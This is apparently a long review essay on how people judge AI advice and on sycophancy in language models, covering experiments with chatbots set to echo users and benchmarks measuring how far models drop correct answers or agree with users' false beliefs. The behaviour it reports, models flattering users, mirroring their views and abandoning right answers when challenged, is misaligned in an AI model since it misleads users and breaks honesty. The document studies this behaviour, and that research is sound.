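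People who ask a chatbot about their careers are in a wicked learning environment. The result may take months to arrive, and an applicant who doesn't get the job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was to blame. The students who received no feedback were in a similar position. Those who received feedback were in a kind environment until the last question, when the assistant with the perfect record gave a wrong answer.

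Older research found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people when historical events had happened and gave them an adviser's best guess and a range. A very wide range shows that the adviser is unsure. The guess itself can also be informative, since an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is plainly ignorant, while 1778 is close to what many people half remember. People can tell much less about an adviser who only chooses between two options.

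In 2021, Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung found that people also came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This helps people identify accurate advisers if their own first answers are mostly right. On questions with two options, for example, someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser on 80% of questions and with an adviser who is always wrong on only 20%. They can use that difference to tell the advisers apart without seeing the correct answers.

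Jones and colleagues deliberately kept students from using agreement as a clue to an assistant's accuracy. They chose questions so that each student had been right about two of the first four and wrong about the other two, and every assistant agreed with the student exactly twice. The finding that people learn nothing without feedback therefore applies best to subjects they know too little about to judge an assistant by whether it agrees with them. People often consult chatbots on such subjects. A user who knows more could learn from agreement, but only if the chatbot doesn't echo them.

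Other features of the experiments limit how far the percentages apply elsewhere. Most chatbot errors are accidents, and a model instructed to defend a falsehood may argue for it more skilfully than one that is mistaken. The researchers picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and they didn't pay participants for accuracy. Each person had all five conversations in a single session. The evidence on what happens without feedback comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university using GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The difference between results with and without feedback is more likely to apply elsewhere than any single percentage.

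### Carrying trust from one question to the next

Even accurate feedback can mislead if the next question is of a different kind. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2024 by collecting about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations of a language model, or of a person, after seeing one of its answers. It is sensible to assume that a person who solves a difficult physics problem can also do simple arithmetic, but the language models of the time often didn't fit such patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because their impressive answers had led people to trust them on questions they handled badly. Models have improved a great deal since, so the study doesn't show where they fail today, but it does show why an assistant's record on one subject may be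 a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

A longer study shows that people may learn little from an assistant that is right. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The researchers had already removed the items that their system got wrong.

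With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. On new items that people judged just after using the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and the whole decline was in spotting fakes. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes the paper's result as a fall compared with before the study started. Unaided accuracy at the start of each session, before that day's help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance.

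The study therefore doesn't establish that using a chatbot made people permanently worse at detecting fake news. Without a control group, it can't rule out that they were tired or had relaxed after letting the chatbot do the checking. The safer conclusion is that a month of occasional corrections didn't teach them to manage alone, though some thought it had. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as "progressive learners," who began as sceptics and grew more confident in the AI. One of them complained in the first session that the AI hadn't cited its sources, but by the last session said it had taught them how to identify true information.

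### Length, stated confidence and sources

Other experiments changed one feature of an answer at a time to test directly which cues people use. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants couldn't have answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to judge by the text.

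Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too optimistic about these questions even if their general opinion of chatbots was correct.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. This mistake fits the cue prediction, since a language model can produce a long, polished explanation whether or not its answer is right.

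Stated confidence worked differently because the researchers could make it a valid cue. A language model assigns each possible answer a probability that partly tracks whether the answer is right, but users don't normally see it. Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people estimated the model's accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same habit of trusting a confident tone thus helped people once the tone carried information, which ecological rationality predicts but a theory that people are simply gullible does not.

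*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people thought aloud as they read a model's answers, followed by a controlled experiment. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation could also reduce over-reliance, but only if people noticed them. An explanation may repeat the answer's error because the same system produced both, whereas a source lets the reader check the answer against something outside the conversation.

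### Advice in a colleague's voice

A cue with no validity can still affect how well people judge an answer. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers looked at mock-ups of chatbot conversations and decided whether they would follow the advice. About half of the advice was wrong. On routine questions with clear answers, such as when to give a vaccine, they followed 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the wrong advice.

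These averages combine results that differed widely between four versions of the chatbot. One was neutral, one quoted statistics about what other health workers did, one told stories about a fellow worker, and one spoke for the state health department. The workers preferred the version that told stories in 53 of its 61 comparisons with other versions. But on routine questions they accepted 90% of its wrong advice and only 75% of its right advice. With the health department version, which they preferred in just 11 comparisons, they accepted 90.5% of the right advice and 9.1% of the wrong advice.

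Both percentages are based on few wrong answers. The 9.1% works out to one accepted out of 11, and the 90% to 18 out of 20. Still, the pattern was similar on harder questions about what to do when a family resists medical advice, where workers accepted all 16 of the storyteller's wrong answers and one of the department's 14.

The theory doesn't easily explain this result. Neither voice was a sign of accuracy, so under the cue prediction workers should have done badly with both, and people who trust official experts should have accepted the department's mistakes. In interviews, workers said that the formal tone made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. The wording may also have helped, because a worker who has studied the department's guidelines can recognise a false statement about them but can't easily dispute a story about what a colleague did. If so, the official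 voice helped by reminding workers of what they already knew, and it might not help a patient who had never had the training.

The preference results also suggest a problem with training assistants on user approval. If developers had asked these workers to rate the four versions and kept the most popular, they would have kept the version whose errors were hardest to spot.

### Whether people only need to think harder

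*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the best evidence that people go wrong through lack of effort. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Its three experiments used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Unlike most questions people ask a chatbot, these require no outside knowledge, so anyone can check the answer by thinking carefully.

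In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one on each question. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they opened it on only about half the questions. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

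Some of the results fit the effort explanation well. Across the three experiments, the chatbot's wrong answers did less harm to people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who enjoyed demanding thought. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not. However, people who are harder to persuade aren't necessarily right more often.

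A 30-second limit lowered people's accuracy overall, but those who consulted the chatbot followed 72% of its wrong answers with the limit and 75% without it. This result fits less well with the idea that people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, since a time limit should then make them accept more.

In the last experiment, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20, and told them after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that received neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

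The chatbot's errors still made people perform much worse than they did unaided. Each person answered one question without the chatbot.

| Group | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When the chatbot was wrong, the unpaid group scored about 12 points lower than they did alone, and the paid group about 19 points lower. The paid group did better in every column, but their higher unaided score also left more room for wrong advice to lower it. Each person answered only one question unaided, so the baseline is rough and the increase from 12 to 19 may not be reliable. Still, pay and feedback together didn't remove the harm, even on questions that people could check in their heads.

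*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. The effect also persisted when people were paid for accuracy. Laziness alone is a poor explanation, because saying "I don't know" takes no more effort than copying an answer.

Lack of effort therefore explains some over-reliance when people could solve the puzzles by thinking carefully. But Shaw and Nave's last experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from effort, because the same people received both money and feedback. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to pay one group without giving them feedback, and give another group feedback without paying them.

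## Experiments in which replies follow the user's own view

An assistant that agrees with its user misleads mainly people who were already wrong, whereas one that is wrong at a fixed rate misleads well-informed and misinformed users about equally often. The dependence prediction is that reliance on an agreeing assistant fails most often among people who were already wrong. To test this, researchers need to compare replies that change with a person's beliefs against other replies.

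### A guessing game with five assistants

Batista and Griffiths tested their mathematical model with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers and that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two". Participants stated a guess and rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed again. They saw two new sequences before their final guess.

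The assistant came in five versions. The confirming version chose sequences that fitted both the rule and the participant's guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The disconfirming version chose sequences that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. The random version ignored the guess and took even numbers from a prepared list. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and the agreeable version had instructions only to praise the participant's thinking.

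| Assistant | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the agreeable version, 11.8% found the rule, so extra praise did no more harm than the chatbot's default behaviour. The choice of examples mattered more. The default chatbot's sequences generally fitted the rule, so it misled people much as the truthful but selective bot did in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. It raised confidence by only 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, but it had a larger effect in preserving confidence that random examples would have destroyed.

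Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. Batista and Griffiths predicted that the confirming assistant would lead to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, but the gap between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be due to chance. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The comparison between the default and random versions was exploratory, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

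Dropout was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who found the puzzle baffling may have given up, which would mean that those who stayed were better at solving it. But even if a sixth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the original group would still have found the rule.

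Random examples worked about twice as well as examples chosen to prove people wrong. This is probably because 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits rules such as equal steps or rising numbers, while a random sequence such as 40, 6, 18 rules out all three. An assistant that always contradicts its user still lets the user's guess determine what evidence appears, and in this task evidence unrelated to the guess was more useful.

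### When looking for confirmation works

In psychology, the positive test strategy means looking for cases that fit one's guess. Klayman and Ha argued that it suits some environments and not others, and two examples show why.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 plants cause a rash, and a gardener suspects 10 plants, 5 of them correctly. If the gardener touches a suspected plant, there is a 50% chance that no rash will appear, revealing a mistake. If the gardener touches one of the 990 plants thought to be safe, the chance of discovering a mistake is 5 in 990, or about 0.5%. Because harmful plants are rare, testing the suspects is much more informative.

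In Wason's puzzle, people naturally guess a narrower rule than the true one, such as even numbers that go up by two when the rule is any even numbers. A person who tests that guess with sequences that follow it, such as 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, will always be told that they fit, whether the guess is right or too narrow. Only a sequence that the guess rules out can show which it is.

In the reverse case, the rule is narrower than the guess. For example, the rule might be "even numbers that go up by two" and the guess just "even numbers". A person who tries 4, 10, 30 because it fits the guess will be told that it breaks the rule. Ecological rationality therefore predicts that looking for confirmation will expose the error quickly, provided that the answers are truthful.

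In Batista and Griffiths's format, people see only sequences that fit the rule. After the reversal, any such sequence would also fit the broader guess, so even the disconfirming assistant could not contradict it. People could still notice that every example went up by two, but they could do so with any of the assistants, so the large advantage of random examples should disappear. If people with the default chatbot still did much worse, the choice of examples couldn't be the whole explanation. The experiment used one rule throughout, so it doesn't test this.

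People also narrow the evidence themselves through the questions they ask. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful may search for "caffeine health risks" and get a page of risks, whereas "caffeine health effects" would have brought up both sides. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, including searches with Google and ChatGPT, in which narrow questions limited how much people changed their minds. Batista and Griffiths note that people neither recognised that their searches were biased nor corrected for the bias.

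Prompting people to allow for the problem had little effect. When Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that gave broader answers to the same narrow questions, people revised their beliefs more. This fits the repair prediction, because changing the environment had more effect than warning people. However, revising a belief more doesn't necessarily bring someone closer to the truth.

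Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that the confirming effect is stronger with chatbots than with search engines, because a chatbot can write whatever supports the view a question implies, while a search engine can only choose among existing pages. An experiment that put the same narrow questions to both would test this.

### Students with mistaken ideas

The dependence prediction mainly concerns people who start out wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student tried to fix two faulty programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program. The programs trained models to predict things such as a person's income, and each contained four planted errors.

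Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions first identified any misconception in the student's message. One chatbot was told to go along with the misconception, while the other was not and tended to correct it. On questions that contained no misconception, the two performed about equally well.

Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, a gain not reliably different from zero. They asked misconceived questions and followed the chatbot's advice at similar rates in both conditions. The same habits therefore produced very different results, as ecological rationality predicts when only the environment changes. Over-reliance took up 47.4% of the students' work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other.

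One student received code unrelated to the real problem, took the chatbot's agreement as a good sign and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." Another student made the opposite error, ignoring the less sycophantic chatbot's correct warning that the model fitted its training data too closely, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of the warning.

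The students got some accuracy feedback because they could see how well their repaired model performed. They noticed that they had made less progress with the sycophantic chatbot, but several blamed their own questions. Feedback on the final result doesn't show which step went wrong, so the feedback prediction probably needs the qualification that feedback can correct people's trust only if they can trace a failure to the advice.

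These effects are large for such a small study, and the results varied widely between students. The less sycophantic chatbot was also better informed than most chatbots, because a second model with the answer key pointed out the student's mistakes to it. Bo and colleagues also asked students to write down their ideas before they began. In pilot sessions, students who only asked what was wrong with the code revealed little about their beliefs, so the more sycophantic chatbot had little to echo and the two chatbots behaved alike.

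### Quarrels and politics

On personal and political questions, researchers often have no correct answer to compare with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, partly solved this problem by using disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In two experiments with 1,605 participants in total, people imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed this person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

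On a seven-point scale, people who read the endorsing reply felt more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the endorsing one.

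Feeling more in the right was a mistake by the forum's standard in the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who had been at fault in the real ones. Some people who became surer they were right about a real dispute may have had good reason to.

Some participants believed the reply came from a person, and others believed it came from an AI system. They trusted the supposed human more, but the endorsing reply shifted their view of the dispute about equally in both cases. If people had simply followed the source they trusted more, the supposed human should have had more influence. Reported trust is therefore a poor guide to how far advice will move people.

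A more serious problem is that the study compared the agreeing chatbot with one that disapproved. Criticism may have made people more apologetic, which would produce some of the gap even if agreement had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an additional experiment with a neutral chatbot, in which a second model removed affirming language from the first model's answers. The experiment included 1,099 people who discussed a conflict. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral version. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, namely whether people felt they were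 in the right and wanted to apologise, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. But it suggests that some of the effect they found came from the critical replies.

The same uncertainty affects the political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking with the sycophantic chatbots.

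Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the first experiment, on gun control, also included an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions and a control group that chatted about cats and dogs. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes. The changes appeared only when researchers told a chatbot to agree or disagree more than it normally would.

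The last experiment compared chatbots that supported or opposed a person's view with facts to chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason that people's attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation explained why they enjoyed the conversation. This matches the number puzzle, where selected examples misled people and praise added little. Removing the compliments might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but not much less misleading.

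### Arguments tailored to the person

A chatbot can also adapt to someone while arguing against their view. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of moving towards their opponent's position were 81% higher than when they debated a human. Without them, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

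*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Training models specifically to persuade, or instructing them to fill their replies with facts, made a greater difference.

The two results are more compatible than they look. Salvi and colleagues' figure compares a tailored chatbot with a human, so it combines the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of tailoring by comparing a chatbot with and without the personal details, using a far larger sample. The units also differ. An 81% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to only about 64%.

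Neither study directly tests the dependence prediction, because the chatbot had a position to defend whatever the user thought. Together they suggest that knowing someone's age and politics does little to make an argument more persuasive. A sycophantic chatbot uses more helpful information: it picks up what the user already believes and changes its conclusion to match.

### Whether people notice agreement, and whether they want it

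Users could protect themselves if they noticed when a chatbot was following their view. In the study by Bo and colleagues, 17 of the 24 students failed to identify the difference between the chatbots. Twelve saw no difference, and five noticed something else, such as the tone or the formatting. The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. People's judgments were even less accurate in the political experiments, where they considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called a chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it was echoing them.

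People become suspicious when agreement comes with too much praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic their chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
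|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the complimentary chatbot seem less sincere and the neutral one more sincere, and it affected trust in the same way. One participant compared the complimentary chatbot to a "yes man". Another, whose neutral chatbot had agreed throughout, thought it did so because "I was making good points". The differences were modest, and attitudes to self-driving cars did not change overall.

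In terms of ecological rationality, these people were using flattery as a cue to insincere agreement, which is sensible as long as the two occur together. If a developer responded to complaints about flattery by changing only the chatbot's tone, the insincere agreement would remain and users would find it harder to detect.

Obvious errors can also show users that a chatbot is unreliable. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people, some of whom used a model that agreed with false statements. These people relied on the model only 58% of the time and trusted it less after the task, whereas trust rose in the comparison group. The students who were debugging programs saw no such obvious falsehoods.

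In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies as 9% to 15% better in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, and 54.6% then chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to cite useful advice.

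Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, so the comparison was between moderate and extreme agreement. Their participants also made decisions with money at stake, while people in the other studies discussed their politics or their private lives. People may like a chatbot that agrees with them but dislike one that agrees too much. If so, competition between companies would limit extreme flattery but leave the milder kind, which users rarely notice.

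### An agreeable chatbot that improved decisions

The most substantial evidence against the more pessimistic accounts also comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as forecasting the stock market, updating a belief after new evidence or dividing money with a stranger. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked with a standard chatbot or talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

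The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's first inclinations than against them. Yet people who talked with it ended up further from those inclinations than people who decided alone. As a result, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together. (A standard deviation measures how widely choices are spread.) This convergence was statistically reliable in 10 of the 30 tasks, while the chatbot reliably pushed people apart in only one. On tasks with correct answers, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

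Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 social and computer scientists, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Agreeable advice can help, as in the earlier example of the half-echoing chatbot. A user who adopts all its answers is right 70% of the time, compared with 60% when answering alone and 80% when adopting an independent chatbot's answers.

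The experiment supports the dependence prediction, which concerns the loss caused by echoing. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the person's leaning than one that did not, compared with 29 points for the standard chatbot. It also made people's choices converge less, though it did not push them further apart than when people decided alone.

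Batista and Griffiths had no group that worked without an assistant. Their default chatbot did badly compared with a source of random evidence, but users of real chatbots seldom have such a source. Their participants could also learn only from the assistant's examples. In an open conversation, a chatbot can mention something the person overlooked, even while it mostly argues for what they already think.

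The result is limited as evidence about accuracy because moving away from a first inclination is an improvement only if the inclination was wrong, and nobody could determine that on the tasks that depended on personal preferences. The gain in accuracy is also an average across people whose first inclination was right and people whose first inclination was wrong. A full test of the dependence prediction would compare how often each group reached the right answer as sycophancy increased.

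Experience with AI may offer some protection. People who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. In Bo and colleagues' study, sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots heavily, although these students were no better at noticing it. But Cheng and colleagues found that the effects persisted regardless of people's familiarity with AI, so experience may help more with practical problems than with quarrels.

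### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but the models of conversation predict that the effects build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also includes a study that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The topics often involved possibly unwise behaviour, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so uncritical support could do harm.

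Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the study's three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also didn't come to rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person, unlike participants in the political experiments. They did report stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. Someone can therefore rely more on a chatbot without becoming surer of their own opinion, and measuring only certainty would not detect this.

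The clearest changes were in how participants related to other people. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as their friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. Friends and relatives are one of the few sources of outside feedback on personal decisions, so a shift away from them could matter more than one would expect from such small differences.

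These findings are evidence against the idea that repeated agreement quickly makes people overconfident, but they are a limited test of the drift that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, and participants chose from 16 topics, so few of them would have heard the same belief confirmed for three weeks.

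## Tests of how far model replies change with the user

In many of the experiments with people, the chatbot agreed because researchers had instructed it to. To learn how much ordinary models adapt, researchers can run tests without human participants, sending a model the same question in several forms and checking whether the answer changes. Without such measurements, the theory can't predict when a cue will mislead users.

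### How a test works

A test question might ask what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought its price down to $40. The answer is $50, but it is easy to add 20% to $40 by mistake and get $48. The researcher first asks the question alone 100 times, because a model's answer can vary between runs, and then asks it another 100 times with "I believe it was $48" added. If the model answers $50 in 95 runs without the user's opinion and in only 70 with it, the opinion has reduced the number of right answers by 25.

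The researcher then repeats the test with a user who believes it was $50. A model that echoes every suggestion looks accurate in this version and inaccurate in the other, so the difference between the two results shows how far its answers depend on the user.

In another version, researchers challenge the model after it answers correctly, to see whether it abandons its answer. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) gives a widely used wording for the challenge, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Researchers can also put a profile of the user, or a long earlier conversation, before the question. A user's profile doesn't affect the price of a coat, so if adding the profile changes the model's answer about the price, the model has adapted to the user.

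Questions without a right answer need a different comparison. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged Reddit posts as independent evaluators with how they then replied to the people who wrote them. The posts came from two forums, one about personal quarrels and one for unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with an opinion as evaluators often told its author that it had some merit, and those that had partly agreed often moved to full agreement or took no position. The models could therefore produce the criticism, but they often softened or dropped it when replying to the author.

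### What the early figures counted

The 58.2% sycophancy rate that Batista and Griffiths cite comes from SycEval, a test that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. *FIGS* (2026) explains that a model answers a mathematical or medical question, and a challenger then disputes the answer at one of four strengths. The weakest challenge simply contradicts the model. The next adds a claim of expertise, the third adds a justification, and the strongest adds a made-up citation.

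SycEval counts any change in correctness after a challenge as sycophancy, including a change from wrong to right. Answers went from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%, so about three quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy were corrections.

But 14.7% understates how often models abandon right answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the model started out wrong. At least 43.5% of cases started out wrong, so at most 56.5% started out right. The models must therefore have abandoned at least 26% of their right answers (14.7 out of 56.5). This figure is more useful than either published one for judging whether an objection will make a model abandon a right answer.

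Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how a plain statement such as "I believe the answer is X" affects models' replies. According to Batista and Griffiths, models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the later stages of the models' internal processing, where the user's opinion overrode facts the models had learned.

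At these rates, a model's agreement can be weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose a user states a view on each of 100 questions and is right on 60. The model agrees with all 60 right views and with 63.7% of the 40 wrong ones, or about 25. The user is then right in 60 of roughly 85 agreements, or 70%. The figure would be 76% with the model family that agrees least often with wrong views and 61% with the one that agrees most often, barely above the user's 60% accuracy before asking.

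Some movement towards the user is rational, however, because a person's opinion is also evidence. If a model is 80% sure of one of two answers and the user, who is right 60% of the time, prefers the other, the model's confidence should fall to 73% by Bayes' theorem. It should keep its answer but sound a little less sure, and switch only if the user is right more than 80% of the time. Atwell and colleagues (2025) compared models with this kind of standard and found that the models moved further towards users' beliefs than rational updating would justify. This is a fairer test than counting changed answers, although it requires an assumption about how reliable the user is.

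### Why one score is not enough

Small details of a test can change its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, which had found that models gave in more often when the user's objection came with the original question than when it came after the answer. Most of this gap arose because one version named a specific alternative answer. The position of a formatting instruction also affected how often models gave in. Such details could change which of two models looks more sycophantic. The models still gave in at every strength of challenge, so the audit did not cast doubt on sycophancy itself.

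Scores on different kinds of sycophancy are also weakly related. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, which scores models separately on picking sides, mirroring the user, favouring work because of who wrote it, and accepting delusions. The correlations between these scores were below 0.3, so scores on one test account for less than 9% of the variation in scores on another.

### Profiles, memory and long conversations

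Most early tests used a fresh conversation, but many people use a chatbot that has some record of them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested the effect of such a record using two-week histories from 38 participants, who had sent an average of 90 queries each. Models gave advice on Reddit quarrels with and without these histories, and a second model judged whether the advice told the poster they had done anything wrong.

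For three of the five models, a short memory profile distilled from the conversation history had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversation increased its agreement by 25%. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1. All the participants were American students, and the tested models date from 2025, so the percentages may not describe current products. The variation between models is more informative, since the same kind of record about the same people had a large effect on one model and no significant effect on another.

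Models also mirrored political views unevenly. Mirroring rose only when a model could accurately infer the participant's views, which GPT-4.1 Mini did for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Users normally cannot see what a model has inferred about them, so they would have trouble telling a slanted explanation from a neutral one.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried not to count justified agreement as a fault. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented users and labelled the claims in them as, for example, false, contested or impossible to verify. An automated grader flagged a reply only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the researchers' judgments on about 92% of examples.

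Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with personal content also raised it, even when that conversation belonged to a different invented user, so matching the individual can't fully explain the effect. A personal conversation may make a model more accommodating to whoever writes next.

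Length alone is a less convincing cause. In this study, a long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. In the study of real histories, however, synthetic conversations with nothing about the user increased agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies used different models, filler and definitions of agreement, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

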